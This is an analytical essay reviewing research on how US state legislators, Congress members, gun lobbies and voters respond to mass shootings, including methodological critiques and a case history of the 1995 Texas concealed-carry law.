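The best-known case is John McKinney, who led the Republicans in the Connecticut Senate and represented Newtown, where the Sandy Hook shooting happened. He worked with Democrats to pass one of the strictest gun laws in the country. His score fell from 0.398 in 2011 to −0.972 in 2012 and −0.997 in 2013, a very large move towards restriction. Chen and Kappelman point out that shifts this large were about as common among legislators whose districts had no shooting as among those whose districts did.

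The dates are also a problem, because nearly all of the drop in McKinney's score came in 2012 and the shooting took place on 14 December of that year. Unless the years refer to something other than when he voted, either he had shifted before the shooting or the yearly score is too noisy to be of much use for judging one person.

### What five legislators said about it

Chen and Kappelman also tried to interview the California legislators whose districts had mass shootings, and five (about 21 percent) agreed. Two Democrats described the aftermath much as Kingdon described a policy window. One wanted to use the moment to give the deaths some meaning, and the other said advocates who wait lose the public's attention before anything can change.

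Overall, the legislators thought they had responded to the shootings, but their votes do not show it. They could still be right, because a legislator can respond by writing a bill, holding a hearing or visiting families, none of which affects a voting score. Kappelman and Chen add in a ProMarket article that a Democrat who already votes for every restriction has no room to move further in that direction. The same is true of a Republican who already votes against all of them.

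A Republican legislator said party leaders had warned that each tweet about gun control would cost the party an extra million dollars to defend the seat. Chen and Kappelman say in a footnote that they cannot confirm this account, but they did confirm that the legislator posted nothing about any gun proposal until 181 days after the shooting.

The paper describes that first post as opposing a permissive policy, but the ProMarket article describes it as opposing a restrictive one. The difference matters if the story is meant to show party discipline, because opposing a permissive policy would be a small act of defiance, while opposing a restrictive one would be loyalty to the party. The story is also a single unverified account from California, where the gap between the parties on guns is wider than in any other state.

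### A different result in Congress

Yousaf's doctoral thesis, *Essays in Empirical Political Economy* (2018), found that mass shootings pushed Republicans and Democrats in the US House of Representatives further apart on gun votes. He scored members' gun votes from −1 to 1, with higher scores meaning more support for loosening the law, and compared districts that had mass shootings between 2001 and 2012 with districts that had none. The average score did not change, but Republicans from affected districts became more permissive and Democrats more restrictive, which widened the gap between them by 0.082, or 0.16 standard deviations.

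In affected districts where the NRA had previously given money to candidates, the gap widened by 0.254, or half a standard deviation, compared with 0.051 in affected districts where it had not. Republicans accounted for most of the additional widening. Yousaf used donations made before the shooting, so the shooting cannot have caused them. But this doesn't show that the money changed votes, since the NRA chooses where to give and may have chosen districts whose Republicans were already inclined to react this way.

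About three-quarters of the widening came from sitting members who changed how they voted. The rest came from new members, particularly Republicans, who voted well to the right of their predecessors on guns.

These figures come from the thesis and are best treated as provisional. Yousaf presents the work as an analysis of voter behaviour in the journal version, *Sticking to One's Guns* (2021), and its main result concerns the Republican share of the vote.

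### How far the two studies disagree

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Yousaf measured the gap between the parties, while Chen and Kappelman reported each party separately. Subtracting their Democratic estimate from their Republican one gives a change in the gap of −0.065, a slight narrowing. If the two estimates are independent, the 95 percent interval runs from a narrowing of 0.37 standard deviations to a widening of 0.20, which includes Yousaf's widening of 0.16. The studies use different scales, so this comparison is rough, but the state data do not rule out an effect of the size he found.

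If the findings really do conflict, the different periods studied could explain it. Yousaf studied shootings up to 2012, and nearly all of those Chen and Kappelman studied came later. The parties moved further apart on guns in the meantime, leaving fewer legislators in the middle who could shift their position.

Unlike state legislatures, Congress votes on guns so rarely that a House member's score depends on a handful of votes that party leaders chose to hold, and a few unusual bills could change the score a lot.

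Another difference is that Yousaf followed districts, so his main figure includes the effect of replacing one member with another, while Chen and Kappelman's main figure tracks individual legislators. This probably explains little of the gap between their results, because Yousaf's estimate for sitting members alone is still 0.063, and Chen and Kappelman again found no average change when they followed districts.

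Chen and Kappelman's study deserves more weight on the question of why states loosen their gun laws. It covers the legislatures that pass these laws, uses many more votes, and handles the timing of shootings more carefully. Shootings may still drive the parties apart, particularly where the NRA is active, but the evidence for this is weaker.

### How the same votes can produce more laws

Republican-controlled legislatures pass about twice as many permissive laws after a mass shooting, and this can happen even if legislators vote as they did before. A bill with majority support still has to be brought to a vote, and in most legislatures the majority party's leaders largely decide which bills get one.

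In a hypothetical chamber of 60 Republicans and 40 Democrats, every Democrat and two Republicans oppose all permissive gun bills. The other 58 Republicans support modest ones, such as a bill to lower permit fees. No legislator ever changes position. After a shooting, members of both parties introduce more gun bills, and the Republican leaders give more time to the ones they like.

| | Year before | Year after |
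|---|---|---|
| Permissive bills introduced | 6 | 9 |
| Permissive bills brought to a vote | 2 | 4 |
| Result of each vote | 58–42 | 58–42 |
| Permissive bills passed | 2 | 4 |
| Restrictive bills introduced | 6 | 9 |
| Restrictive bills brought to a vote | 0 | 0 |

If the number of permissive bills passed doubles in a 100-member legislature, but the same 58 members still take the permissive side of every vote and the same 42 still oppose them, a score built from their votes would stay the same. The restrictive bills never reach the floor, so they don't appear in the floor votes.

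Control of the agenda can produce extra laws only if bills that already have a majority are waiting for a vote. If ten of the 58 Republicans in the example opposed permitless carry, a bill to allow it would fail by 48 votes to 52 both before and after the shooting, however much time the leaders gave it. A backlog of bills with majority support is plausible, because Kingdon describes proposals that sit ready for years, and most legislatures have only a few months to get through thousands of bills.

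This explanation could reconcile the two findings, but neither Luca and colleagues nor Chen and Kappelman tested whether Republican leaders bring more permissive bills to the floor after a shooting. The rise in permissive laws also appears in data from 1990 to 2014, while the votes are from 2011 to 2022, so the two patterns may not have existed at the same time. Alternatively, Republicans across a whole state may become more permissive after a shooting, but the yearly conversion of the scores hides the change.

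Someone could test the agenda explanation with existing records. If it is right, a larger share of permissive bills should get a floor vote after a shooting, and they should pass by about the same margins as before. If legislators are changing their minds instead, bills that used to fail should start to pass.

### Campaign money after school shootings

Interest groups could affect both how legislators vote and which bills their leaders choose. The best evidence on how gun groups react to shootings concerns money in congressional elections. In *Financial Firepower*, Baldwin, Iwasaki and Donohue (2025) tracked spending by pro-gun political action committees, which raise money to support or oppose candidates. They matched this spending by month and district to 503 fatal school shootings between 2000 and 2024.

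An earlier version of one study found that pro-gun committees put about 30 percent more money into a House race in the two years after a fatal school shooting in the district, but only in competitive districts, where the last election was decided by five percentage points or less. The updated journal version, *School Shootings and the Strategic Contributions of Gun Policy PACs* (Baldwin, Iwasaki and Donohue, 2026), puts the rise at 31 percent and adds that committees in favour of gun control increased their spending by 20 percent.

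Most of the 503 shootings, which killed 662 people, were not mass shootings. About four in five of the shootings in competitive districts killed exactly one person. Baldwin and colleagues found no significant spending response to mass shootings outside schools, and their estimate for school shootings with two or more deaths was slightly negative and very uncertain. The study gives good reason to think that gun groups watch school shootings closely, but it doesn't show that they spend more after the kind of mass shooting that precedes the additional permissive laws.

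A fatal school shooting within two months of an election raised pro-gun spending by 1,730 percent in the 2025 version and by 2,820 percent in the 2026 version. For shootings more than two months before an election, the 2025 estimate was small and not statistically significant. The average rise of about 30 percent therefore seems to come almost entirely from shootings shortly before an election. The Stanford Daily's *Pro-gun groups spend big in elections after school shootings, researchers find* (2026) incorrectly gives 31 percent as the increase when no election is near.

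### Why the percentages are unreliable

The percentages also need some caution because Baldwin and colleagues calculated them from the logarithm of the money each district received per month, counting only contributions of at least $10,000. Most districts get nothing that large in most months, and because zero has no logarithm, the usual fix is to add a dollar to every amount. Their sample has 7,778 district-months whether the minimum is $5,000 or $10,000, so they evidently kept the months with no large contributions.

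With this fix, a jump from nothing to $25,000 counts as a change of about 10 in the logarithm. The researchers also counted the contributions and found 0.026 more large ones per district per month, or about one extra every three years in each district. Multiplying 0.026 by 10 gives 0.26, almost exactly their estimate of 0.264, which is equivalent to the 30 percent increase. That increase therefore mostly reflects slightly more frequent large contributions. Had they measured the money in thousands of dollars, the same change would have been about 9 percent. The figures of 1,730 and 2,820 percent probably have the same problem on a larger scale.

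The finding that pro-gun groups respond still looks fairly solid, because it also appears in the plain count of contributions, but it depends on the $10,000 minimum. When the researchers included contributions of every size, they found no effect, and they suggest that small donations are routine and follow the election calendar. That test covers 128,686 district-months, so it appears to include uncompetitive districts as well, and therefore does not isolate the effect of including small donations.

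### What the money is for

Baldwin and colleagues think pro-gun groups spend this money to protect friendly candidates, who could lose their seats because a shooting makes voters more interested in gun control. The groups' focus on close races near elections fits this explanation well. In the 2026 version, the researchers add that spending by the two sides cancels out any measurable effect on the election.

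They also argue that this helps explain why Congress rarely passes gun laws, but that is an inference, since their data cover contributions and not votes in Congress. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Yousaf's thesis, where the gap between the parties widened by 0.122 in safe districts and only 0.038 in closely fought ones. If both are right, the committees spend the most in the districts where votes change the least. The money may help decide who wins a seat but do little to change how the winner votes.

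State legislatures pass the additional permissive laws, so money in state politics matters more here. *Loaded Chambers* (Iwasaki, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 years of campaign contributions with state gun laws and estimates of public opinion. It found that pro-gun contributions lead to looser laws when Republicans hold both chambers and the governor's office, and that laws often go against public opinion. In 36 states, 80 to 90 percent of people support background checks on all gun sales, but only eight of those states require them.

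A gap between public opinion and gun law shows that something other than majority opinion affects policy, but it could be legislators' own beliefs or the views of the smaller group who vote in Republican primaries. Donors also tend to give to people who already agree with them, which makes it hard to tell whether donations change policy or go to legislators who already supported it. Iwasaki and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they call the gap unequivocal evidence that organised interests, not constituents, drive gun policy.

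*The Price of Political Ties* (Baldwin, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2026) found that other companies' committees, unlike gun groups, temporarily withdraw support when guns are in the news and start giving again once attention fades. This leaves politicians' long-run incentives about where they were.

### Why gun-rights supporters are better organised

Money is only part of the pressure on legislators. In *Disarmed* (2006), Kristin Goss asked why a country where most people favoured stricter gun laws had never produced a lasting mass movement for them. She partly blamed government agencies and foundations, which had supported other causes, such as the campaign against smoking, but gave gun control comparatively little. She also blamed campaigners for often pursuing ambitious national laws through experts and lobbyists, when smaller local campaigns would have given ordinary supporters something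 to join and occasionally win.

In *The Political Weaponization of Gun Owners* (2019), Matthew Lacombe analysed decades of editorials from the NRA's magazine, *American Rifleman*, along with letters to newspapers about gun control. The editorials described gun owners as law-abiding, patriotic people whose way of life was under threat. Opponents of gun control described themselves in similar terms in their letters, while its supporters had no comparable shared identity. Lacombe argues that the NRA built this identity over many years and then used it to get members to write to their legislators. The language may be similar partly because the editorials repeated what members already felt.

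Together, these accounts suggest that gun-rights supporters are easier to mobilise because they are organised before a shooting. They belong to clubs, read the same magazines, and see proposed gun laws as a threat to people like them. Gun-control supporters may care just as much in the week after a massacre but have no organisation to keep them involved until the legislature votes a year later.

Reny, Newman and colleagues (2023) found in *Public mass shootings cause large surges in Americans’ engagement with gun policy* that signatures on gun-control petitions jumped after highly publicised shootings, while signatures on gun-rights petitions mostly did not change. A legislator who heard only from people stirred up by the shooting would therefore hear mainly from supporters of gun control. If Republican legislators are responding to pressure when they loosen the law, that pressure is more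 likely to come steadily from organised groups than from a sudden increase in demand among gun owners.

### Whether the balance has changed

Goss and Lacombe mostly describe a period when the NRA was far stronger than its opponents. The NRA later filed for bankruptcy, in 2021, although a court dismissed the case, and in 2024 a New York jury found that its longtime leader, Wayne LaPierre, had misspent its money. Meanwhile, gun-control groups have grown. According to Stanford Law School's *After Fatal School Shootings, Campaign Cash Surges*, Iwasaki sees the 2018 shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida, as the turning point. Since then, gun-control committees have responded to fatal school shootings about as quickly as pro-gun committees, and on nearly the same scale in the most competitive districts.

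Giffords' *the gun lobby spends big to stop reforms after mass shootings* describes the same research differently, and says pro-gun groups still consistently outspend gun-control groups. The two accounts may refer to different periods, since the study goes back to 2000 and gun-control groups responded much less before 2018. Giffords raises money to oppose the gun lobby, so it has some reason to emphasise the lobby's strength.

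The gun-rights movement has not necessarily weakened along with the NRA. Groups such as Gun Owners of America and the National Shooting Sports Foundation, which represents the gun industry, also lobby and give money. Texas adopted permitless carry the same year the NRA filed for bankruptcy. If gun ownership has become an identity, as Lacombe argues, gun owners can keep pressing legislators without the organisation that helped create that identity.

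The growth of gun-control groups probably affects legislation more in states where Democrats control the legislature. There, the groups can give leaders a bill to bring to the floor while the public is paying attention. In Republican-controlled legislatures, they can fill the galleries and help challengers in close races, but Republican leaders still decide which bills get a vote. Stronger gun-control groups could therefore produce more restrictive laws in Democratic states while Republican states continue to pass permissive ones.

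## What surveys and election returns show about voters

Most surveys find that a mass shooting barely changes how many people want stricter gun laws, and the most careful studies of election returns find that Republicans lose few votes, if any, because of one. Republican-controlled legislatures that loosen the law after a shooting are therefore probably not following the average voter. They also have little reason to expect to lose the next election because of the shooting itself.

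Some Republican voters may still want looser gun laws after a shooting. The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers have drawn different conclusions from the same survey.

### One survey, three conclusions

People who live nearer to a mass shooting are more likely to want stricter gun laws, as Newman and Hartman (2019) found in *Mass shootings and public support for gun control*. They used a 2010 survey of 55,400 people and measured how far each lived from the nearest shooting in which at least three people were killed or injured. According to Significance, a statistics magazine, support for stricter laws was 0.07 higher among people who lived closest than among those who lived furthest away. The difference did not depend on which party people supported.

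This comparison cannot show that the shootings changed anyone's mind. The list of shootings went back to 1966, and the average respondent lived 84 miles from the nearest one. Mass shootings may also happen more often in places where people already favour gun control. In *The Effect of Real-World Events on Political Attitudes and Preference Intensity*, Baxter-King (2024) studied a later set of shootings and found that, even before they happened, people living within ten miles of them supported gun control more than people living over 100 miles away.

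Interviewing the same people before and after a shooting avoids much of this problem. Newman and Hartman did this with a panel of about 9,500 people from the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey. Several hundred of them lived within 100 miles of a mass shooting that took place between 2010 and 2012, and the researchers again found more support for stricter laws among them.

David Barney and Brian Schaffner reanalysed the panel in 2019 and reached a different conclusion. They added a third round of interviews, from 2014, and focused on people living within 25 miles of a shooting. On average, these people did not change their views, but Democrats became more supportive of restrictions and Republicans less so. Tufts Now's *Why Mass Shootings Don't Lead to Gun Control* (2019) reports that opinion became more polarised "after each mass shooting". This overstates the finding, because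 Barney and Schaffner estimated an average across many shootings, and their main evidence of polarisation concerns people who lived nearby.

Newman and Hartman replied that many people in the panel had lived near an earlier shooting. If these people are counted as unexposed, the comparison group includes people who have been exposed, and a real effect will look smaller than it is. They reanalysed both the two-round and three-round panels to take this into account and found that people within 100 miles of a shooting were still more likely to support gun control.

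Yamauchi (2020) found that people near a shooting became less likely to answer "don't know" when asked whether gun laws should be stricter. This happened mainly in places that had not had a shooting within 100 miles in the previous decade. The study found neither a general rise in support for stricter laws nor a split between the parties.

The panel probably can't settle this argument. Its interviews were two years apart, so a change of opinion that lasted a few months could easily have faded before the next interview. About half the respondents had dropped out by 2014, and few of those who stayed lived very close to a shooting. Reasonable choices about distance and comparison groups also give three different answers, so none of them deserves much confidence.

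### Interviews soon after a shooting

Rogowski and Tucker (2019) compared panel interviews from shortly before and after the Sandy Hook shooting and found no significant rise in support for gun control, either nationally or in the Northeast, where the shooting happened. PoliSciData's *Mass Shootings Don't Boost Gun Control Support?*, a short summary of the study, adds that this was true across political and demographic groups.

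The result matters because Sandy Hook was among the shootings most likely to change opinion. A national before-and-after comparison also captures any reaction the whole country shared, which a difference-in-differences comparison would subtract, but it can't separate the effect of the shooting from the effects of anything else that happened in the same weeks.

Not all studies of timing agree. *Exposure to Mass Shootings and Voting Directly on Gun Policy* (Markarian and Newman, 2024) cites research that found that support for firearm restrictions rose after prominent shootings.

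Baxter-King had far more data than any of the earlier researchers. The unpublished paper uses nearly 500,000 interviews from a survey that questioned about 6,300 people every week between July 2019 and January 2021. The weekly interviews let Baxter-King compare opinion just before and just after each of the ten mass shootings in that period, although different people answered each week.

Baxter-King measured opinion by counting how many of four restrictions each person supported: background checks on all gun purchases, a ban on assault rifles, a ten-bullet limit on magazines, and a ban on all guns. Baxter-King then compared people within ten miles of a shooting with demographically similar people over 100 miles away. In the 20 weeks after a shooting, support near the site fell by 0.4 percentage points relative to the comparison group. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of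 about 1.8 points to a rise of 0.9, so any real change was small.

This local estimate covers only six of the ten shootings. It leaves out the attacks in El Paso, Texas, and Dayton, Ohio, on 3 and 4 August 2019, because they came less than three weeks after the survey began, and two others because they had too few respondents nearby. The estimate therefore provides little evidence of how people respond when an especially notorious massacre happens in their own town.

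Baxter-King also found no significant divergence between Democrats and Republicans, but some of the tests could have missed a large one. In the days after eight of the shootings, support for restrictions in the surrounding television markets rose about 3 points among Democrats and fell about 5 points among Republicans, but neither change is statistically significant. If the two estimates are independent, the change in the gap between the parties could be anywhere from a 5-point decrease to a 22-point increase.

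The choice of questions also makes the survey less useful for explaining permissive laws. All four items are restrictions, so if a Republican who already opposed them all began to want armed teachers or permitless carry, the survey would have recorded no change. The older panel was better here because people could say they wanted the laws on gun sales to be less strict.

### Caring more without changing sides

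A shooting can affect politics without changing anyone's opinion, by making people care more about the opinions they already have. Baxter-King measured how much people care about gun policy by asking them to choose between invented sets of policies and counting how often they chose a set that included a gun policy they favoured. Someone who cares a lot about guns will accept several unwelcome policies to get the gun policy they want.

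Most of the shootings did not change how often people did this. After El Paso and Dayton, where more than 80 people in total were killed or injured, the rate rose by about four percentage points nationwide, with increases among both Republicans and Democrats. Support for the restrictions themselves stayed about the same.

Of all the survey results, this rise comes closest to supporting the idea that Republican legislators loosen gun laws to please voters who have just started paying attention to guns. But it followed only one shooting, or two on adjacent days. A shooting in Odessa, Texas, at the end of the same month had nearly 40 percent as many casualties and produced no such rise.

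Yousaf reported a similar pattern in his thesis. After a shooting, voters' average position on gun control did not change, but gun policy became more important to them. The parties moved in opposite directions, however, with Democrats wanting more gun control and Republicans wanting less. If this is right, a Republican legislator who loosens the law is moving in the same direction as Republican voters. Barney and Schaffner also found this split, but Newman and Hartman, Yamauchi and Baxter-King did not.

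### How one shooting could push two groups apart

The same mass shooting could make one person want stricter gun laws and another want looser ones, without either person ignoring the facts. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in light of new evidence, offers one possible explanation.

Imagine that a gunman attacks a school in a state where almost anyone can buy a rifle but teachers may not carry guns. Ann and Bob are considering two possible causes of such attacks, easy access to guns and a lack of armed defenders. To keep the example simple, they assume that exactly one of these is the real cause. Bayes' rule then gives:

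odds of easy access after = odds before × (chance of this shooting if easy access is the cause ÷ chance if lack of defenders is the cause)

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in easy access before the shooting | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of this shooting if easy access is the cause | 10% | 5% |
| Chance of this shooting if lack of defenders is the cause | 5% | 10% |
| Belief in easy access after the shooting | 75% | 25% |

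Ann looks at how easily people can buy rifles in the state and thinks an attack there is twice as likely if easy access is the cause as if it isn't. Her odds that easy access is the cause rise from 1.5 to 3, or from 60 to 75 percent. Bob looks at the ban on guns in the school and thinks an attack there is half as likely if easy access is the cause. His odds fall from about 0.67 to 0.33, or from 40 to 25 percent. Their estimates were 20 points apart before the attack and are 50 points apart after it.

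The example works only because Ann and Bob disagree about how likely the shooting was under each explanation. If Bob accepted Ann's figures, his belief in easy access would rise from 40 to 57 percent, while hers would rise from 60 to 75. Two people who share those figures always move in the same direction, even if they start with very different beliefs.

The numbers in the table are also too large for most real shootings. In a country that has had many massacres, one more is weak evidence about what causes them. If Ann and Bob each thought the shooting only 10 percent more likely under their preferred explanation, Ann would go from 60 to about 62 percent and Bob from 40 to about 38. A survey could easily miss a shift that small, which may partly explain why researchers disagree about whether it exists.

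People may not respond like Ann and Bob at all. Baxter-King cites the political scientist Alexander Coppock, who found that persuasive information tends to move people of both parties in the same direction by similar amounts. That is closer to the version of the example in which Bob accepts Ann's figures.

Voters in the two parties could also come to disagree more because they copy their own leaders without reasoning about causes. PsyPost's *Republican rhetoric on mass shootings does not change public opinion* gives some evidence against this, describing research in which changing how lawmakers talked about mass shootings had little effect on what voters believed. But voters might have learned their party's position years earlier, in which case another statement would not change their views.

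### Early evidence that Republicans lose votes

Legislators have more reason to worry about votes than about survey answers. Two studies found that shootings noticeably reduced votes for Republicans.

In the published version of his study, Yousaf found that a mass shooting lowers the Republican share of the vote by 1.7 percentage points in the county where it happens. He got similar results when he compared counties that had a mass shooting with counties where an attempted one failed. Both kinds of county attracted an attacker, so they should be more alike than two counties chosen at random, but the comparison is reliable only if attacks succeed or fail by chance.

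García-Montoya, Arjona and Lacombe (2022) found a larger effect in *Violence and Voting in the United States*. They looked at indiscriminate school shootings between 1980 and 2016, excluding gang violence, suicides and personal disputes, and compared presidential results in the affected counties with results elsewhere. The Democratic share rose by about 4.5 percentage points after a shooting, according to *Enough is Really Enough*, Khan's summary for the American Political Science Association. The rise was about 3.6 points when the researchers compared affected counties only with their neighbours. Turnout did not change.

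García-Montoya and colleagues explain the Democratic gain by arguing that Democrats own the issue of gun control. Luca and colleagues take roughly the opposite view, that Republicans owned the gun issue. Both claims could be true if each party's own supporters trust it on guns. But if García-Montoya and colleagues are right, a Republican legislator should want guns out of the news as quickly as possible, and passing a permissive law is a poor way to achieve that.

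Fatal school shootings had no larger effect than school shootings in general, and it made little difference how long before the election they happened. This is surprising if voters were reacting to the shootings, because a fatal shooting in October should presumably affect a November vote more than a shooting without deaths three years earlier.

By contrast, Hassell, Holbein and Baldwin had already found in *Mobilize for Our Lives?* (2020) that school shootings had no effect on turnout or on either party's share of the vote in federal, state or local elections. All these researchers took their county election results from the same source, so their findings must differ because of which shootings they counted or how they analysed the data.

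### Counties that were already changing

In *Navigating Potential Pitfalls in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2024), Hans Hassell and John Holbein reanalyze the data from all three studies and trace the disagreement to the method of analysis. When they applied the same simple model to each set of shootings, it gave Democratic gains of 2.6 to 8.7 points, even for the shootings that the 2020 study had found to have no effect.

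The simple model is a difference-in-differences across counties, so it misestimates the effect of a shooting if vote shares in counties with and without shootings were already changing by different amounts. The invented figures below illustrate this error using the Democratic vote share at four elections, with the shooting between the third and the fourth.

| | Election 1 | Election 2 | Election 3 | Election 4 |
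|---|---|---|---|---|
| County with a shooting | 46% | 48% | 50% | 52% |
| Counties without one | 46% | 45% | 44% | 43% |

Between the third and fourth elections, the Democratic share rose by two points in the county with the shooting and fell by one point elsewhere. The gap had also grown by three points at each earlier election, so the shooting changed nothing. Difference-in-differences would still give an estimated effect of three points, and comparing the fourth election with the average of the first three would double that error to six.

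Mass shootings happen disproportionately in counties with growing populations, which have been becoming more Democratic for unrelated reasons. Counties without a shooting drifted slightly towards the Republicans. The two groups diverged most clearly after 2004, when García-Montoya and colleagues' estimates also turn from roughly zero to positive.

Hassell and Holbein then tested whether a shooting appeared to affect elections held before it. The simple model showed Democratic gains of roughly two to seven points in earlier elections, some of them 20 years before the shooting. A shooting cannot affect votes already cast, so these gains must reflect something else about the counties.

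Researchers usually correct for this by giving each county its own trend, so that the estimate measures only departures from that trend. With this correction, the estimated gain for the school shootings that García-Montoya and colleagues studied falls from 5.5 points in the simple model to 0.7, which is not statistically significant. Hassell and Holbein could rule out gains above about 1.5 points for these shootings, and above about 1.2 points for the wider set of mass shootings in Yousaf's data.

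### What survives the dispute

Adding county trends can hide a real effect. If a shooting made a county steadily more Democratic over the next five elections, the trend would absorb some of that change and the estimated effect would be too small. García-Montoya and colleagues could also point out that their estimate held up reasonably well in comparisons with neighbouring counties, but neighbours don't necessarily share a trend. A growing suburb and the farming county next to it can move in opposite political directions for decades.

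Hassell and Holbein have a stake in the outcome, since both worked on the 2020 study that found no effect. But they also tried methods that don't require every county to follow a simple trend, and again found little evidence of a large effect. Markarian and Newman, who believe shootings do influence voters, accept the conclusion about Democratic vote shares. The apparent gains before the shootings are hard to explain any other way.

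The problem is common in political science. *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends* (2023) reanalysed 49 studies that used the same type of model. A few clearly violated the assumption about trends, many offered little evidence that it held, and many had too little data to give firm answers once the analysis allowed for possible violations. Luca and colleagues' result on permissive laws seems less exposed to this problem than the vote studies, because it held when they gave each state its own trend.

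A small Democratic gain may still be real. In one version of the reanalysis with county trends, the gain at the first election after a school shooting was 0.8 points and just reached statistical significance. In another, it was a little over one point. Across the full set of models, some estimates were positive and others negative, and few were significant, so the best guess is a gain between zero and one point.

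Even a one-point gain would rarely matter, because in each of these datasets only about 12 to 14 of the country's more than 3,000 counties had a qualifying shooting before any given election. Yousaf's estimate of 1.7 points is just outside the range that Hassell and Holbein consider plausible, so their practical disagreement with him is small. The dispute over the claimed gain of nearly five points matters much more, because a gain that large would decide many local races.

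LSE's *Despite past evidence new research shows gun violence has little impact* (2024), an article based on the reanalysis, suggests that the number of shootings may have desensitised people, but notes that the research does not establish why votes stay the same. A simpler explanation is that a vote for a party covers many issues at once. In four national polls collected by Markarian and Newman about elections for Congress or president between 2014 and 2024, only 2 to 7 percent of people chose guns as the issue that mattered most to their vote.

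### A vote on guns alone

Markarian and Newman looked for an election in which people could vote on gun policy without also choosing a party. On 23 September 2016, a man with a semiautomatic rifle killed five people at the Cascade Mall in Burlington, Washington. Less than seven weeks later, the state's voters passed Initiative 1491, a red-flag law, with about 69 percent of the vote. The initiative had qualified for the ballot before the shooting.

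The researchers used results from about 7,000 precincts, the small areas in which officials count votes. They measured each precinct's earlier views using Washington's 2014 vote on background checks for gun sales. That vote alone accounts for 85.5 percent of the variation in the 2016 result. They controlled for it, along with income, education, race, local gun dealers and the change in the Democratic presidential vote.

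Support for the red-flag law was 3.1 percentage points higher within five miles of the Cascade Mall than further away. The difference shrank with distance, to 1.4 points at 15 to 20 miles and 0.5 points at 20 to 25 miles. Precincts near the mall also supported the law about three points more than precincts near other malls in the state, so the result does not simply reflect who lives near malls.

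The same precincts gave no extra support to Hillary Clinton, the Democratic candidate for president. Some voters seem to have wanted a stricter gun law after the shooting without becoming more likely to vote for the party that favours such laws. The increase in support for the law also didn't vary significantly with how Democratic a precinct was or how it had voted on guns in 2014. This counts somewhat against the idea that shootings widen the divide between the parties' voters, although opposite shifts among individual voters could cancel out in a precinct's total.

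The main weakness is that all the affected precincts surround one mall. If something else, such as a strong local campaign, had made people in that part of Washington more favourable to red-flag laws, the result would look the same. Markarian and Newman treat each precinct as separate evidence, although one shooting is in an important sense only one case, so the estimate probably seems more certain than it is.

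The researchers partly answer this by repeating the analysis for three other shootings. One killed three people at a house party in Mukilteo, Washington, in July 2016. The others were in San Bernardino and Isla Vista, California, where voters decided in 2016 on background checks for ammunition and a ban on large magazines. Support for the gun restrictions on the ballot was higher near all three sites, though by less than in Burlington. California had no recent earlier vote on guns, so the researchers used a 2012 vote on criminal sentencing as a weaker control.

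A three-point rise would not have changed the outcome in Washington, where the proposal won by a wide margin. About 59,000 people voted within 15 miles of the mall, and support there was 2.9 points higher, so the shooting may have added around 1,700 votes. All four shootings were in West Coast states with Democratic governments, and nobody has shown that people near a shooting in Texas or Tennessee would respond the same way.

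### Whether voters punish the loosening itself

These election studies measure how people vote after a shooting, not how they vote after their legislature responds to one by loosening gun laws. Voters might resent the looser law even if the shooting itself did not change their votes. The average effect of a shooting would not reveal this, because most shootings are not followed by a looser law.

A better test would compare Republican legislators who voted for a permissive law soon after a shooting with similar Republicans whose legislatures passed no such law. It would need to include primaries, because a legislator in a safe Republican district is more likely to lose to another Republican than to a Democrat, and primary voters may have quite different views on guns from the general public. General-election results by county can't show whether primary voters reward a vote to loosen the law.

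So far, the evidence best fits the view that voters leave legislators fairly free to act as they like on gun laws. Public support for looser gun laws does not rise after a shooting, and any increase in support for stricter ones is small and local, and mostly does not carry over into votes for candidates. A Republican legislator who already wanted a permissive law has little to lose in most districts by passing it after a shooting, and may gain something if the party's own supporters are paying more attention than usual.

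## Case histories of Texas, Tennessee and Florida

Case histories can show how a particular law came about, which counts and surveys cannot. Texas, Tennessee and Florida have each loosened their gun laws in the years after a notorious mass shooting. In most of these cases, legislators had been pushing the same idea, or even the same bill, before the shooting. The best-known exception is also from Florida, where the Republican-controlled legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle in 2018, about three weeks after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland.

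### Killeen and the Texas carry law of 1995

On 16 October 1991, a man drove his pickup through the windows of Luby's, a cafeteria in Killeen, Texas, and shot 23 people dead. Two of them were the parents of Suzanna Gratia (later Suzanna Hupp), a chiropractor who was eating with them. She owned a handgun but had left it in her car, because Texas banned most people from carrying one in public and she was afraid of losing her licence to practise. Over the next few years she campaigned for a law that would let Texans carry concealed handguns. According to KXXV, a local television station, she told lawmakers that she was angry not with the gunman but with them, for "legislating me out of the right to protect myself and my family".

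Texas passed a concealed-carry law in 1995. The Dallas Observer (2022), drawing on the work of the sociologist Gregg Lee Carter, reports that the state Senate had passed such a bill even before the Killeen shooting. The House had enough votes to pass it too, but a committee that decided which bills reached the floor secretly blocked it. Ann Richards, the Democratic governor, would have vetoed it anyway.

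The next attempt came in 1993, when Richards blocked a carry bill by threatening a veto, according to George Christian on the history website Not Even Past. The legislature then passed a bill for a nonbinding referendum on the question, which she vetoed. In her veto message, quoted in *The evolution of Texas gun laws* (2019), she called the referendum an opinion poll that would waste taxpayers' money and accomplish nothing. Guns became one of the main issues in the 1994 election for governor, which she lost to George W. Bush. In March 1995, the Senate passed a concealed-carry bill by 23 votes to 7, and Bush signed it that May.

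The change of governor was therefore the most important change between 1991 and 1995. The Killeen shooting probably helped the campaign by giving it a spokesperson whose story was hard to answer. Jerry Patterson, the Republican senator who wrote the bill, later said that Hupp gave the key testimony at a Senate hearing, according to Tower History's *Changes in Texas Gun Culture*. The shooting may also have lost Richards some votes by keeping attention on the issue, but Republicans did very well across the country in 1994. A bill that could pass the Senate before the shooting would probably have become law soon after Texas elected any governor willing to sign it.

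Supporters treated the defeat of Richards as proof that Texans wanted the law. The House Research Organization's *License to carry a concealed handgun* (1995), an analysis written for members of the Texas House, gives some reason to doubt this. In a statewide poll that April, 48 percent of Texans opposed letting people carry handguns with a permit and 46 percent were in favour. In a Republican Party referendum the year before, almost 80 percent had supported the idea. A Republican who listened mainly to Republican voters would have thought the idea much more popular than it was in the statewide poll.

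The 1995 law is also a poor example of the Republican pattern, because Democrats still held both chambers. Republicans had only 14 of the 31 Senate seats, so at least nine Democratic senators must have voted for the bill. Views on guns did not yet follow party lines as closely as they later did.

### The argument for armed citizens

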